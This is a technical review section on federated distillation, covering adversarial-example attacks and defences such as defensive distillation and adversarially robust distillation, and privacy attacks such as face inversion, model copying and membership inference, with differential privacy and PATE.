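Distillation can pass on resistance to adversarial examples, but only from a teacher that already has it. It does so most reliably when the student trains on altered inputs. An early claim that distillation creates resistance by itself was wrong. In federated learning, distillation helps slightly when clients train against adversarial examples with the global model as their teacher. It has worked poorly for combining models of different sizes from clients with weak devices.

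### Attacks on a finished model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. Unlike poisoning, it leaves the model's weights unchanged and exploits errors that even an honestly trained model makes, so excluding malicious clients from training doesn't prevent it. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, notes that people sometimes confuse the two because both involve manipulated data.

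A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the model multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 8/255 of its range and lowers the others by the same amount, the score rises by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 8/255 \approx 0.96$. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02.

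For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to choose how to change the input. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that increase the loss while keeping every input value within $\epsilon$ of its original. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks, is a harder test than PGD alone, partly because one of its attacks uses no gradients. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on the model's true robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no change within $\epsilon$ causes a misclassification.

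Federated training does not by itself protect a model from adversarial examples. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a 40-step PGD attack reduced a federated CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 85.8% to zero. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out that because every client has a copy of the model, a single current or former client can design adversarial examples on its own copy and use them against other clients, whose models often make the same mistakes. Their analysis suggests that the examples transfer best between clients with similar data.

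### Why adversarial training is hard for clients

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made against itself:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $L$ without changing any number in the input by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the loss on the altered input. *FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) brought this method into federated learning by having clients run both steps locally.

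The inner search takes a lot of computation. With ten-step PGD, a client runs the network forwards and backwards ten extra times for every batch. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts the total computation at 3 to 10 times that of ordinary training. Adversarial training also needs a large model. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small network reached 66.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.3% under 20-step PGD, while one that needed five times the memory reached 79.7% and 56.8%. Training the large network took 302 megabytes, and the researchers assumed that the weakest devices had only about 60 megabytes available.

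Non-IID data make adversarial training in federated learning even harder. A client whose images are mostly of cats also generates mostly adversarial images of cats, so its model becomes more lopsided than it would under ordinary training. When Zhang and colleagues moved from IID to non-IID data on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 58.8% to 15.3% on clean images and from 22.1% to 8.6% under AutoAttack. Another table in the same paper reports 46.8% clean accuracy for this kind of training on non-IID data, so the near-collapse probably depends on how the researchers divided the data or tuned the training. *FedAPT* (2025) describes a similar problem when clients adapt large vision-language models such as CLIP and each client has only some of the classes. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) proposes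 giving every client some shared IID data, but someone must be willing to share it.

Even when adversarial training works, it protects better against outsiders than against other clients. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), adversarial training raised robustness to outside attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.02 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it did not sufficiently protect against other clients, who can compute gradients on the adversarially trained model itself. On a fake-news dataset, robustness to attacks from other clients was zero. Combining adversarial training with personalised models protected better, because the attacker's model then differs more from the victim's.

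### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Distillation once seemed to avoid these drawbacks. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, which requires no adversarial examples. The defender trains a network at a high temperature $T$, uses it to label the training data with probabilities, and trains a second network with the same architecture on those probabilities, also at temperature $T$. The second network then runs at temperature 1. The researchers expected it to be smoother and to react less to small changes in its input.

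The change of temperature does make the gradients tiny. Suppose that $T = 100$ and the teacher's probabilities for an image are (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). To match them, the student needs logits of about (400, 200, 0), because the softmax divides them by 100. At temperature 1, the same logits give the second class a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the softmax is

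$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j),$$

and this is zero in every entry when one probability is 1 and the rest are 0. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities has no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues reported gradients up to $10^{30}$ times smaller.

But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the model gives every input the same label as before. The same adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find using gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by adapting the attack that the defence had stopped. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two other small changes.

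Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) followed with three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. To make a model choose class $t$ for an altered input $x'$, these attacks work on the logits $Z$ directly and minimise a function such as

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

which still has a usable gradient when the softmax output does not. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the model is more confident in the wrong class.

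| Attack and dataset | Success on ordinary network | Success on distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Original attack, CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% |
| Adapted attack, MNIST | 86% | 96.4% |
| Three new attacks, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

The adapted attack changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Distillation sometimes forced the new attacks to make somewhat larger changes. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example from 0.33 to 0.60, but the altered images still looked like the originals. On MNIST, temperature had almost no correlation with the distance (−0.05), although it had earlier seemed to control the strength of the defence.

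An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and applied them to the distilled one. Nearly all of them worked with $\kappa = 40$, although $\kappa = 20$ was enough between two ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a later attempt to repair the method, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version. These results showed that hiding gradients, known as gradient masking, does not make a network robust, which is why results from AutoAttack deserve more weight than those from a single gradient attack.

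### Learning from a robust teacher

An adversarially trained teacher can pass on some resistance to its student. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) first tested ordinary distillation on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD. The students are all MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, and the WideResNet teachers have about 20 times as many parameters. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and altered inputs.

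| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.8% / 0.0% | 93.5% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 76.5% / 44.5% | 76.9% / 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet | 84.4% / 45.8% | 92.5% / 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust WideResNet (TRADES) | 84.9% / 56.6% | 85.6% / 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet | 59.9% / 28.4% | 25.5% / 1.3% |

The ordinary teacher passed on no robustness, so there is little reason to expect federated distillation among ordinary clients to pass on any. The robust ResNet-18 passed on most of its robustness, while the more robust WideResNets passed on much less. A student can match its teacher closely on the training images and still behave differently on slightly altered versions of them. Including the true labels in the loss can also undo the transfer. On CIFAR-100, giving them 5% of the weight raised the student's clean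 accuracy to 75.9% and cut its robust accuracy to 0.02%.

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) therefore trains the student on altered images. In the notation used earlier for distillation, its loss is in essence

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, q(x)\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(T)}(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change that most increases the student's own classification loss. The teacher sees the clean image, and the student must give the same answer on the altered one. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, this raised the student's accuracy under PGD from 38.2% to 50.2%, higher than the teacher's own 44.5%. The price is that the student has to make adversarial examples throughout its training, which is the cost that distillation on clean images avoids. These tests also used PGD, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

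### Why a stronger teacher can be a worse one

Even with ARD-style training, a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 models of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and counted the images that all 60 got wrong under attack. For MobileNetV2, the smallest network, there were 8,979, or 18% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. There were 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

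In a two-class problem, the gradient for each image is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the student can't represent the feature that identifies an image, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the teacher is also uncertain and gives 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. If the teacher gives 0.99, the gradient stays nonzero until the student fits the image another way, which it can only do by memorising the image's noise. Lee and Chung prove for a simplified two-layer network that this memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust features the student has learned. In their experiments on real images, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well.

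*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) also attributes the problem to overconfident teachers. Its method gives more weight to training images whose adversarial examples transfer between student and teacher, and it had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the methods compared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Neither paper deals with federated learning, but the problem should be most severe for phones and other weak clients, which can only run small students. If the server uses a large robust teacher to help these clients, a teacher that is unsure about the hard images may work better than the one with the highest robust accuracy.

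### The global model as teacher

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to non-IID clients in a method called DBFAT. Each client minimises

$$\rho\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_{\text{loc}}(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{loc}}(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_{\text{glo}}(x)\big).$$

As in ARD, the teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the altered one, but here the teacher is the global model $f_{\text{glo}}$ and the student is the client's local model $f_{\text{loc}}$. The weight $\rho$ is larger for images near the decision boundary, where PGD needs fewer steps to push an image into the wrong class.

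On non-IID CIFAR-10, DBFAT reached 52.2% accuracy on clean images and 21.2% under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training reached only 15.3% and 8.6%, but the best alternative tested came close to DBFAT, with 48.2% and 19.4%. Distillation accounts for little of the gain. Removing the KL distillation term lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and average accuracy under four individual attacks by 1.0 point, while removing the weighting lowered them by 3.7 and 1.9 points. DBFAT also keeps honest clients' models close to the global model, which could help a poisoning attack persist, as Khan and colleagues found for other methods of this kind.

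### Robustness for clients that cannot afford it

DBFAT still requires every client to do adversarial training. Hong and colleagues asked whether a few powerful clients could do it for the rest. Their method, FedRBN, relies on batch normalisation rather than distillation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$. Adversarial inputs produce different internal signals from clean ones, so the network keeps a separate set of these statistics for each. A client that trains only on clean data has no adversarial statistics, so the server estimates them by averaging those of the powerful clients, giving more weight to those whose clean statistics are similar to that client's. The weaker client then trains on clean images using both sets of statistics.

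The test used digits from five sources, such as handwriting and house numbers, divided among 50 clients. When 20% of the clients used adversarial training, FedRBN reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 55.8% under seven-step PGD. When all clients used it, accuracy was 84.9% and 62.0%, but training took about two and a half times the computation. In a separate test with AutoAttack, FedRBN reached 48.3%, compared with 32.9% for FedAvg with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 84.2% for both.

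This result did not hold on harder tasks. Tang and colleagues compared FedRBN with several other methods for weak devices, using 100 clients with non-IID data. The other methods all add adversarial training to an existing system. FedET, like FedDF, combines the clients' models by distillation, so each client can train a model that fits its device. In FedRolex, each client trains part of the large model. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

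| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Every client trains the full model | 79.7% / 55.0% | 46.6% / 18.4% |
| FedDF | 47.8% / 18.7% | 6.7% / 4.1% |
| FedET | 40.7% / 5.1% | 11.5% / 2.4% |
| FedRolex | 67.1% / 53.5% | 30.2% / 9.8% |
| FedRBN | 84.8% / 39.8% | 78.4% / 0.0% |

On Caltech-256, which has 256 classes of larger images, FedRBN kept its clean accuracy but lost all its robustness. PGD alone reduced its accuracy to 3.1%. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of clients that had the resources for adversarial training.

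The two distillation methods did worst on CIFAR-10, partly because their models were poor in general, but those models also lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack. FedDF kept 39% of its clean accuracy, compared with 69% when every client trained the full model. Tang and colleagues explain that robustness in small local models doesn't ensure robustness in a global model with a different architecture. The original FedDF also distils on unaltered inputs. If the researchers kept that step, the result fits the earlier finding that distilling on clean images often fails to pass on robustness. Using ARD's loss on the server might help, and the server is best able to handle the extra computation.

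Their own method, FedProphet, avoids distillation. It divides the large model into modules small enough for weak devices and trains them one after another, adding adversarial changes to each module's input. On CIFAR-10 it reached 77.8% accuracy on clean images and 59.2% under a 20-step PGD attack. These results are close to those from training the full model (79.7% and 56.8%), and FedProphet used 80% less memory.

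*DART* (2025) runs on the server and adds no work for the clients. It trains the combined model on separate unlabelled data to give consistent answers on corrupted inputs, and uses distillation from the original model to preserve accuracy on clean inputs. However, it addresses accidental corruption, which is easier to resist than changes that an attacker has optimised.

A malicious client can also use distillation to fake robustness. Zizzo and colleagues designed an attack on Krum, the version of Multi-Krum that keeps only one update. The attacker uses distillation to help create a model that appears robust to the defender but fails against simple modifications of the adversarial attack. A server that tests submitted models with one standard attack could therefore accept a model with no real resistance.

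## Does distillation reduce the leakage of private data?

Sharing predictions usually leaks less private data than sharing weights, but it still leaks some. Using only predictions, servers have reconstructed approximate faces of people in the private data, built models as accurate as a client's own, and identified some of the records a client trained on. Only differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, gives a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it often reduces accuracy a lot.

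### Why predictions should leak less than weights

In FedAvg, the server can run each client's model on any input and attempt gradient inversion. In federated distillation, it receives only each model's scores on inputs that everyone already has, and the messages are usually shorter.

A server that has a client's weights can calculate the client's predictions, so the predictions can't reveal anything that the weights don't. But this doesn't show how much less they reveal. Predictions on public inputs must depend on the private data to some extent, or the clients would learn nothing from exchanging them. Fenoglio and colleagues found that even predictions on random inputs can transfer much of what a model has learned.

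### Reconstructing faces from a gap in confidence

*Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) reconstructed faces with an attack called paired-logits inversion. The paper calls the server malicious, but the server follows the protocol and never sees a client's weights, gradients or architecture. The attack needs a public dataset that contains clear photos of other people, as well as pictures in which the targeted people are masked, blurred or much younger.

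A client that has trained on clear photos of someone recognises that person more confidently than a server that has seen only the altered pictures. The attack uses this gap:

1. The server trains its own classifier on the public data.
2. It runs the classifier on the clear public photos and pairs each prediction with the client's prediction for the same photo. It then trains an inversion network to recreate the photo from the pair.
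3. It calculates which pair of predictions a private photo of the target person should produce.
4. It feeds that pair to the inversion network, which outputs a face.

In the third step, the server looks for predictions in which both models favour the target person $j$ but its own model remains unsure. It adds the two models' probabilities for $j$ to $\alpha$ times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its own prediction, and maximises the total. The client's ideal prediction puts all its probability on $j$. With $J$ people in total, the server's ideal probability for $j$ is

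$$p_j = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{J-1+e^{1/\alpha}},$$

and the other people share the rest equally. For 1,000 people and $\alpha = 0.2$, the server's model would give the target about 0.13 and everyone else about 0.0009.

Takahashi and colleagues tried to reconstruct 200 people from each of three datasets. The table compares their success rates against FedMD with those of an earlier inversion attack that uses only one model's predictions.

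| Public pictures of the targets | One client | Ten clients | Earlier attack, ten clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred (FaceScrub) | 94.0% | 74.5% | 7.0% |
| Younger (LAG) | 60.0% | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Masked (LFW) | 99.5% | 79.0% | 10.0% |

A reconstruction counted as a success if it resembled the average of the target's private photos more than the average of anyone else's. The researchers acknowledge that the attack therefore recovers a typical face for each person, not an actual photo. This is a serious leak in face recognition, where each class is one person. If the class were "pneumonia", the same attack would presumably produce a typical scan and reveal little about any individual patient.

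The attack was weaker against DS-FL, whose public data have no labels. With ten clients, it succeeded for 62.5% of the people in FaceScrub but only about 15% in the other two datasets. All the models were small, with a single convolutional layer, and the researchers tested no defences. They also report that gradients leak more than logits, which supports the case for sharing predictions instead of gradients.

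### Copying a client's model

*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a semi-honest server that can't choose the public data and doesn't know the client's architecture or how the private data are distributed. The server aims to train a model that performs as well as the client's, which it could then use for attacks that require access to a model.

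Their attack, AdaMSA, keeps the logits that a client sent in earlier rounds. If $p^t$ are the logits from round $t$, the attacking model learns to match

$$\hat p^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, p^t, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t.$$

With $T = 10$ and $T_0 = 2$, rounds 8, 9 and 10 have weights of 8/27, 9/27 and 10/27. If the client's logit for some class rose from 3 to 4 to 5 over those rounds, the target would be about 4.1. Later rounds get more weight because the client's model is better trained by then, while earlier rounds add slightly different predictions for the same images.

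The main experiments used $T_0 = 3$, which combines four rounds. The table compares the accuracy of the client's model with that of two copies, one of which was made from only the final round's logits.

| Private data | Public data | Client's model | Copy from final round | AdaMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | MNIST digits | 83.0% | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | SVHN | 71.1% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
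| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51.1% | 51.2% | 53.5% |

AdaMSA's copy of a client's model is as accurate as the original even when the public images show animals and vehicles and the private ones show house numbers. Choosing unrelated public data is a poor defence because it lowers the client's accuracy as much as the copy's, by about 17 points.

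Equal accuracy is only indirect evidence that the server has copied a particular client. All the clients learn from the same consensus, and in these experiments their private data had the same distribution, so a server that trained on the consensus alone might do about as well. AdaMSA also matched the client when the data were skewed (64.0% for both), but a more direct test would check whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the client. A copy also doesn't by itself reveal any training record.

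### Perturbing the logits

Wan and colleagues propose a defence called FedLP, in which the client alters its logits before sending them. In each round, it draws a random number $Z$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and adds it to one class's logit for every public image. It chooses the class that would most disrupt the training of a copy. Since it can't see the attacker's model, it uses its own model from the previous round, $\theta_{T-1}$, as a stand-in:

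$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_i \big\| G(\theta_{T-1},\, p_i + Z e_j) - G(\theta_{T-1},\, p_i) \big\|_2.$$

Here $G$ is the gradient for training a model on the given logits, and $e_j$ is 1 for class $j$ and 0 for the others. If the logits for an image are (4, 2, 0) and the client adds 1 to the second, the probabilities change from (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) to (0.72, 0.27, 0.01).

The expected KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is provably at most $\sigma^2/4$. This bound limits the harm to training, but not what an attacker can learn.

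In the experiments on handwritten digits, FedLP limited the copy to 70% accuracy, and the client's accuracy fell about 8 points less than it did with ordinary Gaussian or Laplace noise. On house numbers, FedLP limited the copy to about 61%, but the client's accuracy fell 12 points, from 71.1% without protection to about 59%, which was no better than the copy's.

FedLP's design is also weak because it adds the same number to one class's logit for every image, which is equivalent to changing one bias in the model's last layer. A server that trains on the altered logits can still learn everything else about the model. If the server knows the defence, it only has to work out which class was changed and by how much in each round.

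### Which records did a client train on?

*Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) also lets the server choose the public inputs for each round, which FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus all allow. The server otherwise follows the protocol and sees only predictions.

Its first attack estimates how common each class is in a client's private data. A model tends to give higher probabilities to the classes that were most common in its training data, even on images of something else. In one test, a model trained mostly on cats and trucks gave pictures of horses average probabilities of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck". The server therefore sends the client a balanced set of public images and averages the client's probabilities over all of them.

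For DS-FL on CIFAR-10 with highly skewed data ($\alpha = 0.1$), the attack's estimate of the class distribution had a KL divergence of 0.11 from the truth, compared with 1.93 for a random guess. Random guessing is a weak baseline when the data are nearly balanced ($\alpha = 10$). Its divergence is then 0.42, but assuming that all classes are equally common would give about 0.05, not far from the attack's 0.01. The leak matters most for skewed data, where it could reveal which diseases a hospital treats.

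The second attack is membership inference, and the server carries it out by slipping the record in question into the public dataset. The client then returns its prediction for that very record. Models are usually more confident about records they have trained on, but some records are easy for any model, so the server needs a comparison. If the clients have similar data, it can use the other clients' predictions. It converts each client's probability $p$ for the correct label into a score,

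$$\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and checks whether the target client's score is unusually high. Suppose the other clients' scores average 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target client gives a probability of 0.95, its score is 2.94, about four standard deviations above the average, and the record was probably in its training data.

If the clients' data differ too much for this, the server creates its own comparison models by distillation. It trains 32 students on the target client's predictions for other public inputs. The students behave much like the client's model but are often less confident about the records it was trained on. The table gives the share of training records this version identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of other records, compared with the 1% that guessing would identify.

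| Private data | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 10$ | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 10$, CIFAR-100 as public data | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, $\alpha = 10$ | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Purchase (shopping records), $\alpha = 10$ | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.4% |

Cronus's filter against malicious clients does not protect privacy here, because the server receives each client's predictions before filtering them. Cronus still leaks slightly less than DS-FL in most rows, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to its use of probabilities instead of logits.

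A result of 35.8% is alarming if half of the candidate records are in the training data, because 97% of the flags would then be correct. If only one candidate in 100 is in the data, about three quarters of the flags would be false alarms.

These results come from the first round of collaboration, when the models still overfit heavily. CIFAR-10 clients were only 55% accurate on new images before they collaborated. In later rounds, the distillation-based attack weakened and then levelled off. Less local training also reduces leakage. For DS-FL, 8.1% of training records were identifiable with two passes over the private data per round, compared with 15.4% with six.

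A client could prevent most of the leakage with little effort by refusing to give predictions for records it has trained on. The server can still train a student on the client's other predictions and query the student instead, or query the client with slightly altered copies of the record. These workarounds identified 4.5% and 4.2% of training records on CIFAR-10, compared with 20% to 22% when clients answered every query.

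Shi and colleagues conclude that federated distillation leaks less than sharing weights. They cite an attack on shared weights that distinguished training records from other records with 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while two attacks on federated distillation reached 67% and 75%. The comparison is rough because the first attacker was a server and the other two were clients.

### Students that reveal their teachers' data

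An attacker who never sees a client's predictions may still have access to a student model distilled from them. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a student reveals its teacher's training data. They trained many teacher–student pairs, including each record in the teacher's data for some pairs and omitting it for others, and learned how its presence changed the student's predictions.

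On average, students leaked less private data than their teachers, but distillation gave some records almost no extra protection. For the 5% of records that distillation helped least, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records. The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student.

A teacher's predictions for some records can reveal whether it trained on a different one. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a photo of a red parrot, using only the teacher's predictions for ten other pictures. Only two of those showed birds, but most of the rest had similar red tones, and training on the parrot made the teacher assign them a slightly higher probability of being birds. Across all records the attack was weak, finding 0.1% of the training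 records at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and it took 4,000 comparison models. But it uses the kind of information that a server in federated distillation receives.

Leakage was worse when the student's data contained near-copies of the teacher's. Lowering the distillation temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the share of records identified at a 0.1% false-alarm rate to about a quarter, with little effect on accuracy. This may help against an attacker who has only the student, but it doesn't help against a server that receives the scaled logits, because the server can reverse the scaling.

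Jagielski and colleagues used one teacher at a time in their experiments. In a federation, averaging many clients' predictions should dilute the traces of any one record, but they did not test this.

Language models leak in a similar way. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answer to a question and the teacher, which can see a reference answer, corrects it word by word. The student never sees the reference answer. The attacker has the question and the reference answer and wants to know whether they were in the training data.

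Lu and colleagues scored the attack by how often it ranks a random training record above a random one from outside the training data. Guessing would score 50%, and the attack averaged 87.5% across 15 students. It looks for words to which the student gives a higher probability than any of eight comparison models does. When the attacker could see only text, not probabilities, the attack still scored 66% to 85%.

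### Distillation as a defence against membership inference

Some researchers nevertheless use distillation as a defence. The data owner keeps the teacher private and releases only the student. Jagielski and colleagues mention two earlier versions of this defence, one that chooses inputs for the student that are sufficiently unlike the teacher's training data and one that repeats the distillation.

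Testing such a defence by an attack's average accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 8% of the training records with certainty and guesses the rest is right only 52% of the time, yet the people behind that 8% have no protection. For this reason, Jagielski and colleagues looked at individual records, and researchers now often report how many records an attack finds at a low false-alarm rate.

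Defences based on distillation mostly protect one finished model, but in federated learning with shared weights, an attacker can also watch the model change from round to round. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *United We Defend* that attempts to use these defences in federated learning have failed against attacks that follow a record's loss throughout training.

### What differential privacy guarantees

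Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, this means an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outside records can correctly flag at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times 1% of the training records. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 2.7%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 3,000, so the formula rules out very little. The limit applies to every attack, whatever the attacker knows, whereas a defence that has only withstood certain attacks might fail against a new one.

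A client can get this guarantee by training with DP-SGD, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise. The guarantee also covers any predictions the client makes with the model, so it protects against a curious server. Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD with DS-FL on CIFAR-10, using the membership attack that compares clients with one another.

| Noise level | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Training records found at 1% false alarms | Error in estimated class shares (KL) |
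|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee | 59.1% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | over 5,000 | 41.3% | 2.1% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% | 0.10 |

Adding a little noise stopped most of the membership attack but lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and $\varepsilon$ was so large that the formal guarantee was worthless. Even $\varepsilon = 231$ allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about $10^{100}$, and at that setting the model was only 21% accurate. The attack that estimates class shares became less precise but still worked. This is unsurprising because differential privacy at this level hides single records, not the make-up of the whole dataset.

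Privacy protection can reduce performance less when training starts from a capable model. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B in three ways, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and DP-LoRA, which adds differential privacy at $\varepsilon \approx 8$. Each table cell gives the improvement over the original model in percentage points, then the attack's ranking score.

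| Training method | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00 / 92% | +3.98 / 97% | +0.57 / 85% |
| LoRA | +2.50 / 65% | +2.46 / 79% | +0.14 / 66% |
| DP-LoRA | +1.67 / 49% | +0.04 / 50% | +0.07 / 51% |

DP-LoRA made the attack no better than guessing, but it kept only a third of the improvement in mathematics and almost none in medicine, where privacy matters most.

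### PATE's noisy vote

Distillation can make differential privacy cheaper. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). They split the private data into separate parts and train one teacher on each, with no privacy protection. The teachers then vote on labels for some public inputs. If $n_j(x)$ teachers choose class $j$ for input $x$, the student receives only the label

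$$\arg\max_j \big\{\, n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \,\big\},$$

where $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution and a smaller $\gamma$ means more noise. Each private record belongs to only one teacher, so changing it can change only one vote. The noise hides a change that small.

Each label has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon = 2\gamma$, which is 0.1 for the value used, $\gamma = 0.05$. The losses add up, so the student is trained on few labels and also learns from unlabelled public data. For 100 labels, a standard calculation gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 5.80. A finer calculation takes into account that a label reveals almost nothing when nearly all the teachers agree, because no single vote could have changed it.

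With this finer accounting, the student reached 98.00% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 2.04$ and 90.66% on SVHN at $\varepsilon = 8.19$. DP-SGD had earlier reached 97% on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 8$. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites a later study in which PATE also did better than DP-SGD when both used the same $\varepsilon$.

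*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improved the vote by replacing the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values, and by giving the student no label when the teachers disagreed. Labels from such votes use the most privacy budget and are also the most likely to be wrong. On a task with 150 kinds of character, these changes cut $\varepsilon$ to a quarter or less and raised accuracy. The researchers report useful models at $\varepsilon$ below 1.

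PATE suits federated learning because each client can act as a teacher, as *SEDML* (2021) describes. The privacy guarantee then covers a client's entire dataset, since replacing all of it changes only one vote. But noise is more likely to reverse the result when there are few clients. If 250 clients split 185 to 65 between two classes, noise at $\gamma = 0.05$ reverses the result only about 0.5% of the time. If five hospitals vote four to one, the same noise reverses it about 46% of the time.

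Clients with very different data would also disagree more often, so the 2018 version would withhold many labels, especially for classes that appear in only a few clients' data.

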